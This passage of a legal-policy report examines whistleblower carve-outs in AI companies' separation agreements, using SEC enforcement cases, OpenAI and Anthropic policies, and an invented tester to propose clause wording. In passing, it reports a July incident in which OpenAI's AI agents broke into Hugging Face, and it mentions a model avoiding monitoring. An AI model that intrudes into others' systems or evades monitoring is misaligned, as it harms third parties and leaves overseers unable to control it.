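KBR's wording is less suitable in what it lets people report. It covers "possible violations of federal law or regulation", plus other disclosures that federal whistleblower law protects. But some of the main rules for AI companies are state laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Ruth's company promised six weeks of testing in its framework, it may have broken California law without breaking any federal law, and KBR's wording would not clearly let her report it.

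The word "possible" matters in that phrase because an exception that covers only "violations" requires Ruth to be right about the law before she reports, although finding out whether the company broke the law is the investigator's job. A carve-out for "truthful" reports has a similar problem, since an honest person can get a date or a number wrong. Reasonable belief is a better standard because it protects someone who had good grounds but turns out to be mistaken. Whistleblower statutes have their own versions of this test, so the drafter should write the standard into the contract instead of referring to "disclosures protected by law", which leaves Ruth to look it up.

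No version of "possible violations" covers a danger that is clearly lawful. Mehdi Ansari, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, says in *Whistleblowing Developments* (2025) that the main federal protections generally depend on a report of unlawful activity. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover some risks that may not yet be illegal. It had not become law by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies.

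Without waiting for Congress, a company can give permission in its own contract to report a substantial danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. Some people will use this permission to reargue decisions they lost at work, and the company may object to that and to the vagueness of "danger." But the recipients are officials who deal with weak complaints all the time, and a weak report will probably take up an afternoon of somebody's time. The contract can stop the company from suing Ruth or taking back her $60,000, though it can't protect her from everything the company might do.

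### Other promises that defeat the exception

CBRE, a commercial real estate company, paid $375,000 even though its separation agreement had a carve-out that named the SEC. The SEC (2023) announced that between 2011 and 2022, CBRE's departing staff could get separation pay only if they signed a release stating that they had filed no complaint against the company with any federal agency. In 2015 CBRE added the usual sentence that nothing in the agreement prohibited filing a charge with the SEC and similar bodies. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) explains that the SEC read the new sentence as covering only complaints made after signing, so it did not help someone who had already complained.

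Suppose Ruth had written to the SEC in February 2027, and her company used CBRE's wording. On 1 March she would have to lie in a signed contract or turn down $60,000. She could ask the company to delete the sentence, but then it would probably guess why. A company can put an employee in this position without meaning to, because such statements look routine and it wants to know that its payment has ended the dispute.

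D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that mainly runs hedge funds, took longer over the same mistake, and its case is the best test of whether a later clarification can rescue a bad contract. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) sets out the dates:

- In March 2017 the firm emailed all staff that nothing in any of its agreements stopped them from going to regulators, with documents, and without telling the firm. It put similar language in its policies, and staff had to confirm every year that they had read them.
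- In April 2019 it added a carve-out to its employment agreements, and by September nearly all current staff had signed the new version.
- In June 2023, after the SEC had started investigating, it finally revised the release that departing staff had to sign. Until then, they had to confirm that they had filed no complaint with any government body.

About 400 people signed that release between 2011 and 2023, some with millions of dollars of deferred pay at stake. The firm paid $10 million. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the firm's terms had at first discouraged from contacting the agency.

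The 2017 email was about as clear as such an email can be. The SEC did not explain at length why the email failed to cure the release, but there are two likely reasons. A person leaving in 2022 signed the release last and her money depended on it, so she would naturally take it more seriously than an old email to the whole firm. The email also gave permission to report, while the release concerned whether she had already done so. The 2019 carve-out had no effect on the release because it began "Notwithstanding the provisions of Section 4(b)(i)", which was part of the confidentiality section of the employment agreement.

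A drafter should therefore begin the carve-out with something like "nothing in this agreement or any other agreement with the company", and then delete any terms that contradict it. CBRE's carve-out also had broad opening words, and they were not enough on their own. The drafter must check the terms on confidentiality, non-disparagement, cooperation with the company's lawyers, return of documents and secrecy of the agreement itself. D. E. Shaw's case also weakens OpenAI's reply to the 2024 complaint, because D. E. Shaw too had a good policy alongside a bad contract.

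The penalties bear little relation to the number of signatures. CBRE paid less than $470 for each of the 800 or so people it later contacted about the release, while D. E. Shaw paid about $25,000 per release and J.P. Morgan about $50,000. The whistleblowers at OpenAI wanted a fine for each agreement. At these rates, the fines for 500 agreements would total between about $235,000 and $25 million. Even $25 million would be a small sum for OpenAI, so the publicity would probably do more harm to a company of its size.

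### Documents

An official may want proof, and Ruth's strongest proof is probably a test schedule or an email. Many carve-outs mention only "communicating" or "reporting", so she has to guess whether she can attach anything. D. E. Shaw's 2019 wording explicitly allowed staff to provide confidential information, "including documents", unless a law or legal privilege protected them.

The clause on returning company property can make the carve-out hard to use. If Ruth handed everything back on 1 March, she would have no documents to give the SEC on 2 March, even though the agreement permits it. If she kept copies, the company might accuse her of theft. The carve-out could let her keep copies of documents that she obtained in the normal course of her work and that reasonably relate to a report. A company that dislikes this could instead let her leave the copies with her lawyer, which would keep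 them off her personal laptop.

The company can reasonably exclude the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and passwords from the exception. Regulators and legislators don't need either to understand that the company skipped four weeks of testing. Privileged legal advice is another normal exclusion. The list should stay short and specific, because an exclusion for "trade secrets" or "proprietary information" could cover nearly every document a researcher has opened.

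### Keeping the reward

Debevoise explains that when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. If Ruth's report led to a $20 million penalty, she could get between $2 million and $6 million. An award is far from certain, as the SEC awarded only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, much less than in previous years, but somebody who may never work in her industry again would have good reason to care about the possibility.

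Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, let departing staff file charges and take part in investigations but had them give up "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" from any agency. Arnold & Porter point out that this wording never mentioned whistleblower awards, but the SEC read it as a waiver of them, and Monolith paid $225,000. OpenAI's old contract contained a similar waiver.

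Companies have a legitimate reason to want part of this waiver. Ruth's $60,000 is meant to settle her own claims, and the company does not want an employment regulator to win her a second payment for the same dismissal. The drafter can keep the waiver but limit it to compensation for claims she has released. Mondaq's *SEC Fines Private Employer For Language In Employee Separation Agreements* quotes Monolith's corrected agreement, which covers awards separately. In it, the company promises not to impede a person's ability to "seek or receive any monetary award or bounty" for whistleblowing.

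### How OpenAI and Anthropic word it

Neither company's current exit agreement is public, but each has published a policy with a sentence or two on reports to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company in advance. The policy names Congress as one such authority and gives the example of the California attorney general's hotline, which staff can use to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The word "concerns" is broad, and the policy elsewhere defines AI safety concerns to include any good-faith worry that a product could harm people, so Ruth could tell a senator about a danger that breaks no law. The 2024 version also used the word "concerns", but it listed only enforcement agencies as recipients.

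The newer text is worse on documents. In 2024 OpenAI said it did not prohibit people from providing "documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 passage on outside reporting doesn't mention documents, and another part of the policy counts taking them out of OpenAI's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". An employee would therefore have to know the law to tell whether taking a document counted as theft. The phrase "in advance" is also slightly too narrow, because it leaves open whether she has to tell the company afterwards. KBR's wording ruled out requirements both before and after a report.

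A bigger problem for anyone about to leave is that the policy applies to "OpenAI Personnel", a term that leaves out former employees. It covers employees, interns, contractors and others providing services to the company, and an appendix adds former employees where European Union law requires it. AIWI also found that OpenAI had not made its promises against retaliation clearly enforceable beyond what the law already provides. A departing employee should therefore ask for the outside-reporting sentence to be included in the exit agreement. OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse because it has already published the sentence.

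Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is narrower, covering reports of "potential violations of law" to "appropriate government authorities". The word "potential" helps, because the reporter doesn't have to be right. But the wording doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, however serious. California's SB 53 narrows this gap, because a company may break the law by failing to follow its own published safety framework. The gap remains for dangers that the framework doesn't address, which may well be the most worrying ones.

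It is harder to say whether a legislator is an "appropriate" authority. Congress is part of the government, and a committee that oversees technology companies seems an appropriate place to report. But when people report a crime to "the authorities", they usually mean the police or a regulator, so the company could argue that the appropriate authority for a violation is whoever enforces the law in question. Ruth would have a decent case under this wording, but she would have to be willing to fight it. Adding "including members of Congress and their staff" would remove the doubt.

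Neither sentence forbids anything by itself, and Anthropic may give wider permission in documents it has not published. When Anthropic first released a reporting policy, AIWI noted that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and that other policies, then unpublished, covered other violations of law. The narrow wording matters if the underlying confidentiality agreements forbid disclosure in general, because staff can then disclose only what the exceptions allow.

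### Repairing a defective clause

Suppose Ruth's exit agreement contains this invented carve-out:

> Nothing in Section 6 (Non-Disparagement) prevents Employee from responding to inquiries from any agency that enforces federal law, or from reporting violations of that law to such an agency after notifying the Company, provided that Employee shares no Company documents and gives up any resulting payment. Employee confirms that she has made no complaint about the Company to any agency.

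She can't report the shortened testing, though she might easily think she can. A drafter could fix the clause in nine steps.

1. Delete the last sentence. Ruth can now sign honestly even if she wrote to the SEC in February. If the company wants to know about lawsuits, it can ask about those, but it should leave out sealed ones, because some whistleblower cases begin under seal.
2. Extend the exception from Section 6 to the whole agreement and to every other agreement or policy. This lets her report the shortened testing, which the confidentiality clause covers, and show the official her exit agreement.
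3. Replace "responding to inquiries" with "communicating", and add that she can start the conversation. She no longer has to wait for a question from someone who doesn't know what to ask.
4. Remove the duty to notify the company, before or after the report. She can now report anonymously.
5. Add other government bodies and legislators, with their committees and staff. She can take the matter to her senator, a state assembly member or a public institute that tests models.
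6. Replace "violations of federal law" with possible violations of any law and substantial dangers to the public. She can report a breach of SB 53, or a two-week test that is perfectly legal and still frightening.
7. Make reasonable belief the standard. If she has good grounds but turns out to be wrong, the company can't treat the report as a breach.
8. Permit relevant documents, with a short list of exclusions, and let her keep copies despite the clause on returning property. She can send the test schedule.
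9. Limit the waiver of payments to compensation for claims she has released. She can accept a whistleblower award and still can't collect twice for her dismissal.

The trade-secret notice and California's sentence should go in separate paragraphs, with a line saying that they do not narrow the exception. The repaired clause might then look like this, although a lawyer would need to check it against the law where Ruth works:

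> Nothing in this agreement, or in any other agreement with or policy of the Company, limits Employee's right to communicate with any government body or official, or with any member, committee or staff of Congress or another legislature, about what she reasonably believes may be a violation of any law or a substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger need not involve a violation of law. She may communicate on her own initiative and need not ask or tell the Company, before or afterwards. She may keep and provide documents she obtained in the normal course of her work and that reasonably relate to the report, except model weights, passwords and privileged legal advice. She may give source code and security details to agencies but not to legislators. She may receive any award for information she provides. She gives up only personal compensation for claims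 released in this agreement.

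## Writing an exception for public warnings about safety

The repaired clause lets Ruth tell her senator on 2 March 2027 that her manager cut the next model's testing from six weeks to two. It doesn't let her tell the public, because it covers only disclosures to government bodies and legislators. If her agreement also has a general ban on criticism, she can't even post her opinion that the company tests too little.

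She may have good reason to want a wider audience, since the senator may never read her letter and the businesses deciding whether to buy the model in September won't see it. But the law gives her little help. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as explaining that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government or raise a matter internally, but not when they go to the press or a private organisation. The sentence that California requires in exit agreements probably doesn't help her either if the two-week test is lawful. So her freedom to warn the public depends mostly on what her contract allows.

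### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles. Six of the 13 signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Under the principles, a company would:

1. Neither make nor enforce any agreement that bans criticism over "risk-related concerns", and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
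2. Set up an anonymous way to take these concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise the concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

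The third and fourth principles are similar but differ in the kind of information they cover. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signer, counts anything non-public about a company as confidential. Trade secrets and intellectual property are the smaller part of this information that explains how the systems work and that another organisation could use to copy them.

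Ruth can say she distrusts the leadership under the first principle, because that reveals nothing confidential. The cut in testing is confidential but wouldn't help a rival build anything, so she could publish it under the third. If the danger came from a secret training method, she could describe the method only under the fourth, after other channels had failed.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and mentioned the company's anonymous hotline, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The hotline partly meets the second principle, but the spokesperson did not commit OpenAI to any of the four. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

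### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic has since promised something close to the first principle. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, rules out imposing non-disparagement terms on staff, job candidates or leavers "in a way that could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any such clause in an agreement Anthropic offers "will not preclude raising safety concerns", and the signer may disclose "the existence of that clause".

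Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, retains the promise word for word. The changelog doesn't record when the promise first appeared, but it was probably in version 2.0 of October 2024, when Anthropic revised its commitments on internal and external accountability.

The words "impede or discourage" give employees unusually broad protection. Anthropic would arguably break its promise by using a clause that technically permits warnings but is so vague that a nervous departing employee keeps quiet. The right to disclose the clause also helps, because a former employee who says nothing about Anthropic can at least explain why. But she can reveal only that the clause exists, and it isn't clear that she can quote it.

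The promise does not cover contractors. A bigger weakness is that it is part of a policy that Anthropic itself calls voluntary. The company issued five versions of that policy between February and July 2026, and its board can approve another without asking anyone who has left. Anthropic made a separate statement to people who had signed earlier agreements, but someone leaving now should ask for the promise to be included in her own contract.

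### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' whistleblowing policies for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on many criteria, including an explicit statement that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. On that criterion, Anthropic got 10, OpenAI and Google got 7 each, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0.

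The institute's score sheet gives the criteria but not the reasons for each mark, so readers can't tell what would have earned Google another three points. AIWI takes the zeros to mean that those companies have not publicly disclosed any such protection. Their contracts may be better or worse than a zero suggests.

High marks need similar caution. Google also got 10 for protecting people who go to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, yet some of its London staff had contracts that banned them for life from criticising Google. The marks seem to measure policies rather than the contracts people sign. They are also about a year old, and AIWI repeats the same numbers from what it calls the latest edition, dated January 2026.

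For the same index, the Future of Life Institute collected a case that is more informative than Meta's zero. Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging the company. Meta said in its defence that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. An exception for safety concerns might have helped her, depending on how it defined safety.

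### What counts as a safety concern

Anthropic's policy does not define "safety concerns". The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats", and Anthropic notes that it handles other concerns elsewhere. A lawyer for the company could therefore argue that the term covers only concerns about catastrophes. Saunders defines a risk-related concern much more broadly, as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future.

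The table applies both meanings to some things Ruth might want to say. Several of the answers are judgement calls.

| Ruth's statement | Catastrophes only | Any harm from a system |
|---|---|---|
| The model could escape its operators' control | Yes | Yes |
| The model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Scammers can use the model to rob pensioners | Probably not | Yes |
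| An army uses the model to choose targets | Unclear | Probably |
| The leadership would launch a model that had failed a test | Probably | Probably |
| Her manager shouts at people | No | No |

An exception for safety warnings clearly covers accidents, but it clearly covers misuse only when the result would be severe enough. A company that wants to let people talk about fraud should include fraud in the exception's definition of safety.

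Military use is difficult to cover because Ruth may object to it even when the model works as intended. If the model picks the wrong building as a target, she can call that an accident. But if it picks the right one and she objects to the company selling the model for that purpose, the company could say that her objection is political and not about safety. A drafter who wants to protect that objection has to mention lawful uses, because "accident and misuse" would not cover them.

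The exception needs a limit on complaints about poor management. Saunders gives the example of an employee who uses a regular invitation to post about safety work to attack her manager, for reasons unrelated to the systems she develops. He treats this as an abuse, which seems right. But managers also cause safety problems. Ruth should be able to criticise her manager's decision to cut the testing, while the company can fairly ask her to leave out his temper. A workable test is whether the conduct affects how the company builds, tests, secures, sells or releases a system. Under that test, she could mention his shouting if it made testers afraid to report failures.

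### Confidentiality and the dismissals at OpenAI

If the exception covers every row of the table except the last, but applies only to the ban on criticism, Ruth can publish "I think the company tests its models too briefly." When a journalist asks how briefly, she can't answer, because the confidentiality clause covers the figure. The company can then reject her warning as a vague complaint from someone it dismissed. Anthropic's promise has the same gap, since it concerns only non-disparagement terms.

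The dispute over the three staff whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026 turned on the handling of information, and it shows how little an exception for criticism would do in such a case. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. A week after the dismissals they published a four-page letter, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes along with the reasons each says they heard:

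- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked.
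- Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

The letter also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

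OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader even agreed "strongly" with their recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have an ordinary reason to protect.

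OpenAI has not published specific accusations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may describe the same conversations, since a researcher who explains to METR how a model avoids monitoring is raising a safety concern and may also be disclosing sensitive information.

A better exception for public criticism would not have settled this, because OpenAI did not accuse anyone of criticising it. An exception for public warnings might not have helped either, since conversations with METR are private. The Right to Warn letter addressed private disclosures by listing an independent organisation among the recipients, and a drafter could do the same. Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups, but a company can still permit them by contract and require the group to keep what it hears confidential.

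The three criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week, and none of the reports describes exit terms for them. Their criticism is consistent with OpenAI's stated practice of leaving non-disparagement clauses out of standard exit papers, but it is also possible that they signed nothing or that OpenAI decided not to object.

### The employer's case, and narrower drafts

A company has good reasons not to let every former employee decide what to publish. A newspaper's readers include competitors and hackers. If one of these employees posts details of a security weakness, deleting the post the next day will not undo the damage. The employee may also mistakenly believe that a detail is harmless.

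She could also have the facts right but misunderstand them. The company may have cut testing to two weeks because AI now runs the tests faster. To prove this, it might have to reveal how the tests work.

The Right to Warn letter conceded much of this, since its signers agreed to protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But here too, a company could call nearly everything a trade secret. Saunders's definition is narrower and more useful, because a testing schedule would not help anyone copy a model. But it doesn't deal with security. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards wouldn't help a rival build one either, yet Ruth plainly shouldn't post them, so the contract needs a separate exclusion for them.

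Anthropic has already written similar terms for the outside experts who review its risk reports. They must keep confidential information secret, such as intellectual property, national security matters and a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can publish anything else, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. A departing employee could ask for the same terms, but with a complete list of what is confidential. The reviewers' list only gives examples, so the company could later add other details, such as the length of a test.

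Another way to protect secrets is to have a third party give the warning. Saunders suggests an independent organisation that hears confidential concerns. It could announce that it has received several about an issue and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly, without revealing the details. This should satisfy most employers, but the public would again get a vague warning and would have to trust the organisation.

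The last option is to make people wait before going public. In one of Saunders's examples, an employee called Eve reports a concern through an anonymous process that promises a response within 30 days. When she hears nothing, she talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. A wait gives the company time to fix the problem or to explain to Ruth why two weeks is enough, which might make going public unnecessary. It's better to let Ruth speak if 30 days have passed and she still has good reason to think the danger remains. If she could speak only when the company hadn't replied, any reply within the 30 days would keep her quiet permanently.

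Combining these ideas might produce something like this:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement with the Company prevents Employee from publicly stating opinions or public facts about harm that the Company's AI systems cause or could cause, whether through accident, misuse or lawful use. This includes decisions about how the Company builds, tests, secures, sells or releases them. Employee may also give confidential information about such harm to an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and has agreed to protect the information. She may publish confidential information about such harm if she has reported the concern to the Company's board or a government body, 30 days have passed, and she reasonably believes the danger remains. She need not wait if she reasonably believes serious harm could happen sooner. She may publish only what readers need in order to understand the concern.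 She may not disclose source code, model weights, passwords, details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, or technical details that would help a competitor copy a system. She may disclose and quote this clause and any restriction on what she may say.

The company would give up some control under this clause, and it may reasonably want a higher standard than "could cause" for confidential facts. It could ask for a substantial danger, as in the exception for government reports. That standard would exclude minor complaints about a product but still cover Ruth's.

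With this wording, Ruth can publish her distrust of the leadership on 2 March. If she reports the shortened testing to the board that day, she can publish her concerns about the testing on 1 April, five months before the launch. A colleague who makes the same report on 20 August would normally have to wait until 19 September, when the model would already be on sale. The colleague could speak before the launch only if they had good reason to expect serious harm within those 30 days.

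## Freeing people who signed earlier agreements

Better wording in an exit agreement helps only the people who sign the new version. Suppose Tom, another invented tester, left Ruth's company in June 2024, took $40,000 and promised never to criticise the company. In March 2027 he reads the same safety report as Ruth and notices the same missing tests. Ruth can post about them because the company has since dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement, but Tom can't because he signed the old one.

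The company could free Tom in four ways. It could sign a release from the clause, which would end his obligation. It could agree with him on an amendment that rewrites part of the contract. It could promise him in writing not to enforce the clause, which would stay in the contract. Or an executive could make the same promise aloud, to staff or to a reporter. Tom could post his criticism under any of these if the company kept its word. The differences matter if it doesn't, perhaps because a new chief executive takes over or a competitor buys the company.

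### The four methods compared

| What the company does | Whom it binds | Can the company withdraw it? | Affiliates and successors | What Tom could show a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a release from the clause | The company | No | Normally binds a successor, but an affiliate only if it joins in | The signed release |
| Agrees an amendment | The company and Tom | Only if Tom agrees | Same as a release | The contract and the signed amendment |
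| Makes a written non-enforcement promise | The company, if the promise is clear | Often, for remarks Tom hasn't made yet | Doubtful unless the promise mentions them | The letter or email, and evidence that he acted on it |
| Gives an oral or public assurance | The company, if the speaker had authority and made a clear promise | Often, for remarks Tom hasn't made yet | Doubtful | A recording, post or witness, and evidence that he acted on it |

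A release can be a single sentence: "The Company permanently releases Tom from Section 6 of the agreement dated 14 June 2024." In California that is normally enough even if Tom gives nothing in return, because section 1541 of the state's Civil Code recognises a written release without payment. Under English law, the company would have to get something from Tom, if only £1, or use a deed, a document it signs with extra formalities. A letter containing only that sentence might therefore not free a past signer in London.

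An English company with hundreds of past signers could release them with a deed poll, which the company signs alone for the benefit of a described group, such as everyone who signed its exit agreement before 2025. The company wouldn't need their signatures, but it would still have to tell them about the deed.

An amendment is better when both sides want to keep part of the clause. For example, Tom might agree to stay quiet about his dismissal if he can discuss the company's products. In both places an amendment normally requires each side to give something, so a release is safer for a change that benefits only Tom. He should also read the whole document, because the company could use it to add a new restriction.

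Affiliates matter because the company that employed Tom may not control everything he stands to lose. OpenAI's staff held their units through a separate company, so a promise from the employer alone would not clearly stop that company from blocking a sale. The old non-disparagement clause also protected OpenAI's officers and investors. California and English law sometimes let people enforce a contract that others made for their benefit, so a careful release would prevent those officers and investors from enforcing the clause.

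### When Tom can rely on a promise

Without a release or an amendment, Tom would probably have to argue waiver or reliance. A company waives a right when it knows about the right and chooses to give it up. If Tom posts a criticism and the company writes back that it will take no action, it has probably waived any claim over that post, but not clearly over his next one.

Promissory estoppel protects someone who reasonably relies on a promise and would suffer if the other side went back on it. Suppose the company emails Tom on 3 May that it will never enforce the clause, and he publishes an article on 10 May. A new chief executive withdraws the promise on 1 June, and Tom publishes another article on 8 June. He has a good defence for the May article in either place, but a weak one for the June article. The company might also demand that he take the May article down, and it is harder to predict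 who would win.

The promise has to be clear. "We will not enforce the clause" is much better for Tom than "we do not intend to enforce the clause", because a company can describe its intentions honestly and then change them a month later.

California and English law differ in two ways that could matter to him:

- Many contracts allow changes only in a document that both sides sign. In California, the two sides can waive that requirement, sometimes just by how they behave. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that such a requirement is generally effective, although it left some room for people who had relied on a promise.
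- An English court will usually let Tom use reliance only as a defence, and may let the company return to its original rights after reasonable notice. A Californian court can also enforce a promise that he relied on, which would help if he had to sue, for instance to recover money the company had withheld.

Tom also needs proof of his release. An email to his old work address won't help if he lost access to the account when he left. An assurance at a staff meeting is worse, because former employees weren't there and current employees may lose access to the recording when they leave.

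### OpenAI's memo and the mutual exception

OpenAI used more than one of these methods in May 2024. In a memo of 23 May, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised in the memo not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have signed. OpenAI went further in a separate press statement, saying it would release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

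A promise to release someone later is not itself a release, so a past signer's position depended on the email she received. Former employees quoted three versions in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*:

- Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 got an email saying that the company "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision".
- Another email said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".
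- Beth Barnes heard that OpenAI would release her from those two provisions in her general release. For other documents she had signed, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" them.

The 2017 employee's email is the strongest because it releases the recipient immediately. The email about the whole agreement covers more, including the secrecy clause, but states only an intention. Someone who received that email would have a fairly good defence if they published a criticism, but would still have reason to worry about what OpenAI might do in ten years.

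Barnes doubted that the email OpenAI sent her was legally binding, because her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. If California law applies, she probably had little to fear. A release arguably ends an obligation without changing the contract, and OpenAI would look absurd if it disowned its own email because nobody had signed it. But a former employee who lost that argument in arbitration could have owed damages and OpenAI's legal fees. OpenAI could have removed the doubt with a one-page letter for both sides to sign.

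The 2017 employee also wanted to say publicly that OpenAI had released them, but realised that they were still bound not to reveal that the agreement existed. They wrote to human resources and got permission, but said they would have hesitated to speak if they hadn't thought to ask.

The memo left open whether critics could sell their units. Some readers on LessWrong pointed out that it also didn't mention the company's power to buy units back at what the company considered a fair price.

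The exception for mutual clauses is harder to assess, because OpenAI didn't say how many people it covered. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which could mean anything from 51% to 99%. A company may make such an exception simply because it feels that it shouldn't cancel a two-sided agreement without asking the other side, but OpenAI could have asked each of these people.

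The exception also meant that a former employee who didn't get an email might not know why. OpenAI might have thought her clause was mutual, or it might have had an old address for her. It was especially hard to tell if her agreement was ambiguous, for example if it said the company would instruct two executives not to criticise her. The secrecy clause made it risky to discuss this with former colleagues.

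### The list of possible signers

Within nine days of the memo, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported a release. To help find out who was still bound, the post invited people to say so if they were free. The "canaries" in the title refer to statements that some companies post to say they have received no secret government demand for data, and take down if they receive one. Each announcement by a former employee was meant to make the silence of the others more informative.

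The list counted people who had left OpenAI and might have signed. Some never did, so subtracting five from 500 does not show that about 495 people were still bound. One commenter said he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. He had left before any of his equity vested, so OpenAI had no vested units to threaten.

The post gives a rough idea of how uncertain the list was. At various times, it highlighted nine people with influential jobs in AI policy or safety testing. Three of them replied that they had never signed, and Barnes replied that OpenAI had recently released her. People who are free to speak are more likely to reply, so these four replies don't show that four-ninths of the whole list were free.

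People OpenAI had released also had reasons to keep quiet. Some may have thought the secrecy clause still applied. Others may not have seen the post, or may have disliked discussing their contracts on a public forum. One participant in the discussion had not heard from anyone OpenAI had left out, which is weak evidence that most people got an email.

The list's compilers described it as incomplete, so it could also miss people who were bound. Someone with only a non-enforcement promise fits neither group, because the clause remained in her contract even if OpenAI didn't plan to use it.

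The list was still useful for finding people whose silence mattered most. It included staff at the American and British government institutes that tested AI models and, according to the post, nobody could properly evaluate a company while bound not to criticise it. A commenter objected that officials already avoid public criticism so they don't look partisan, and would probably not feel restricted in their official work. That is plausible for a technical report, but less convincing if an official wants to explain publicly why she disagrees with the company. The institute also can't plan around a restriction she isn't allowed to mention.

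### Anthropic's statement and the argument over it

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a LessWrong comment that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company was free to say so. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against people who raised safety concerns, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal them.

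Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this looked like a plain lie. He was confident that at least one agreement had clearly banned the employee from mentioning the non-disparagement clause. The agreement Neel Nanda posted supports Habryka, because it required both sides to keep its existence secret. Other former employees described the secrecy terms as explicit, and at least one attempt to push back on them failed. McCandlish may have been thinking of vaguer agreements, or may not have known about Nanda's, but "unclear" was a poor description of Nanda's agreement.

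McCandlish replied, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone could now discuss having signed one "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it". Habryka said this still didn't answer his question, which was whether Anthropic had asked employees to sign such agreements. He had a point, as a simple "yes" would have been more candid.

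For a past signer, though, the reply improved on the original statement. It plainly covers Nanda, who could have worried that his agreement was too clear to qualify if Anthropic had lifted secrecy only where the wording was unclear.

McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour "all of Anthropic's" non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, for example from mutual agreements. This most naturally means that Anthropic would keep its own promises not to criticise people. It doesn't clearly exclude people with mutual agreements from the benefit of the statement, whereas OpenAI expressly excluded them from its release. A nervous former employee could still misread the sentence as excluding them, and McCandlish could easily have added that people with mutual agreements were also free to raise safety concerns.

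The promise about safety concerns leaves the clause in the contract, so Anthropic might change its position before someone who waited until 2028 published a warning. The promise also doesn't cover criticism of how Anthropic treats its staff, and a former employee would have to judge for herself whether a complaint about its lobbying counts as a safety concern.

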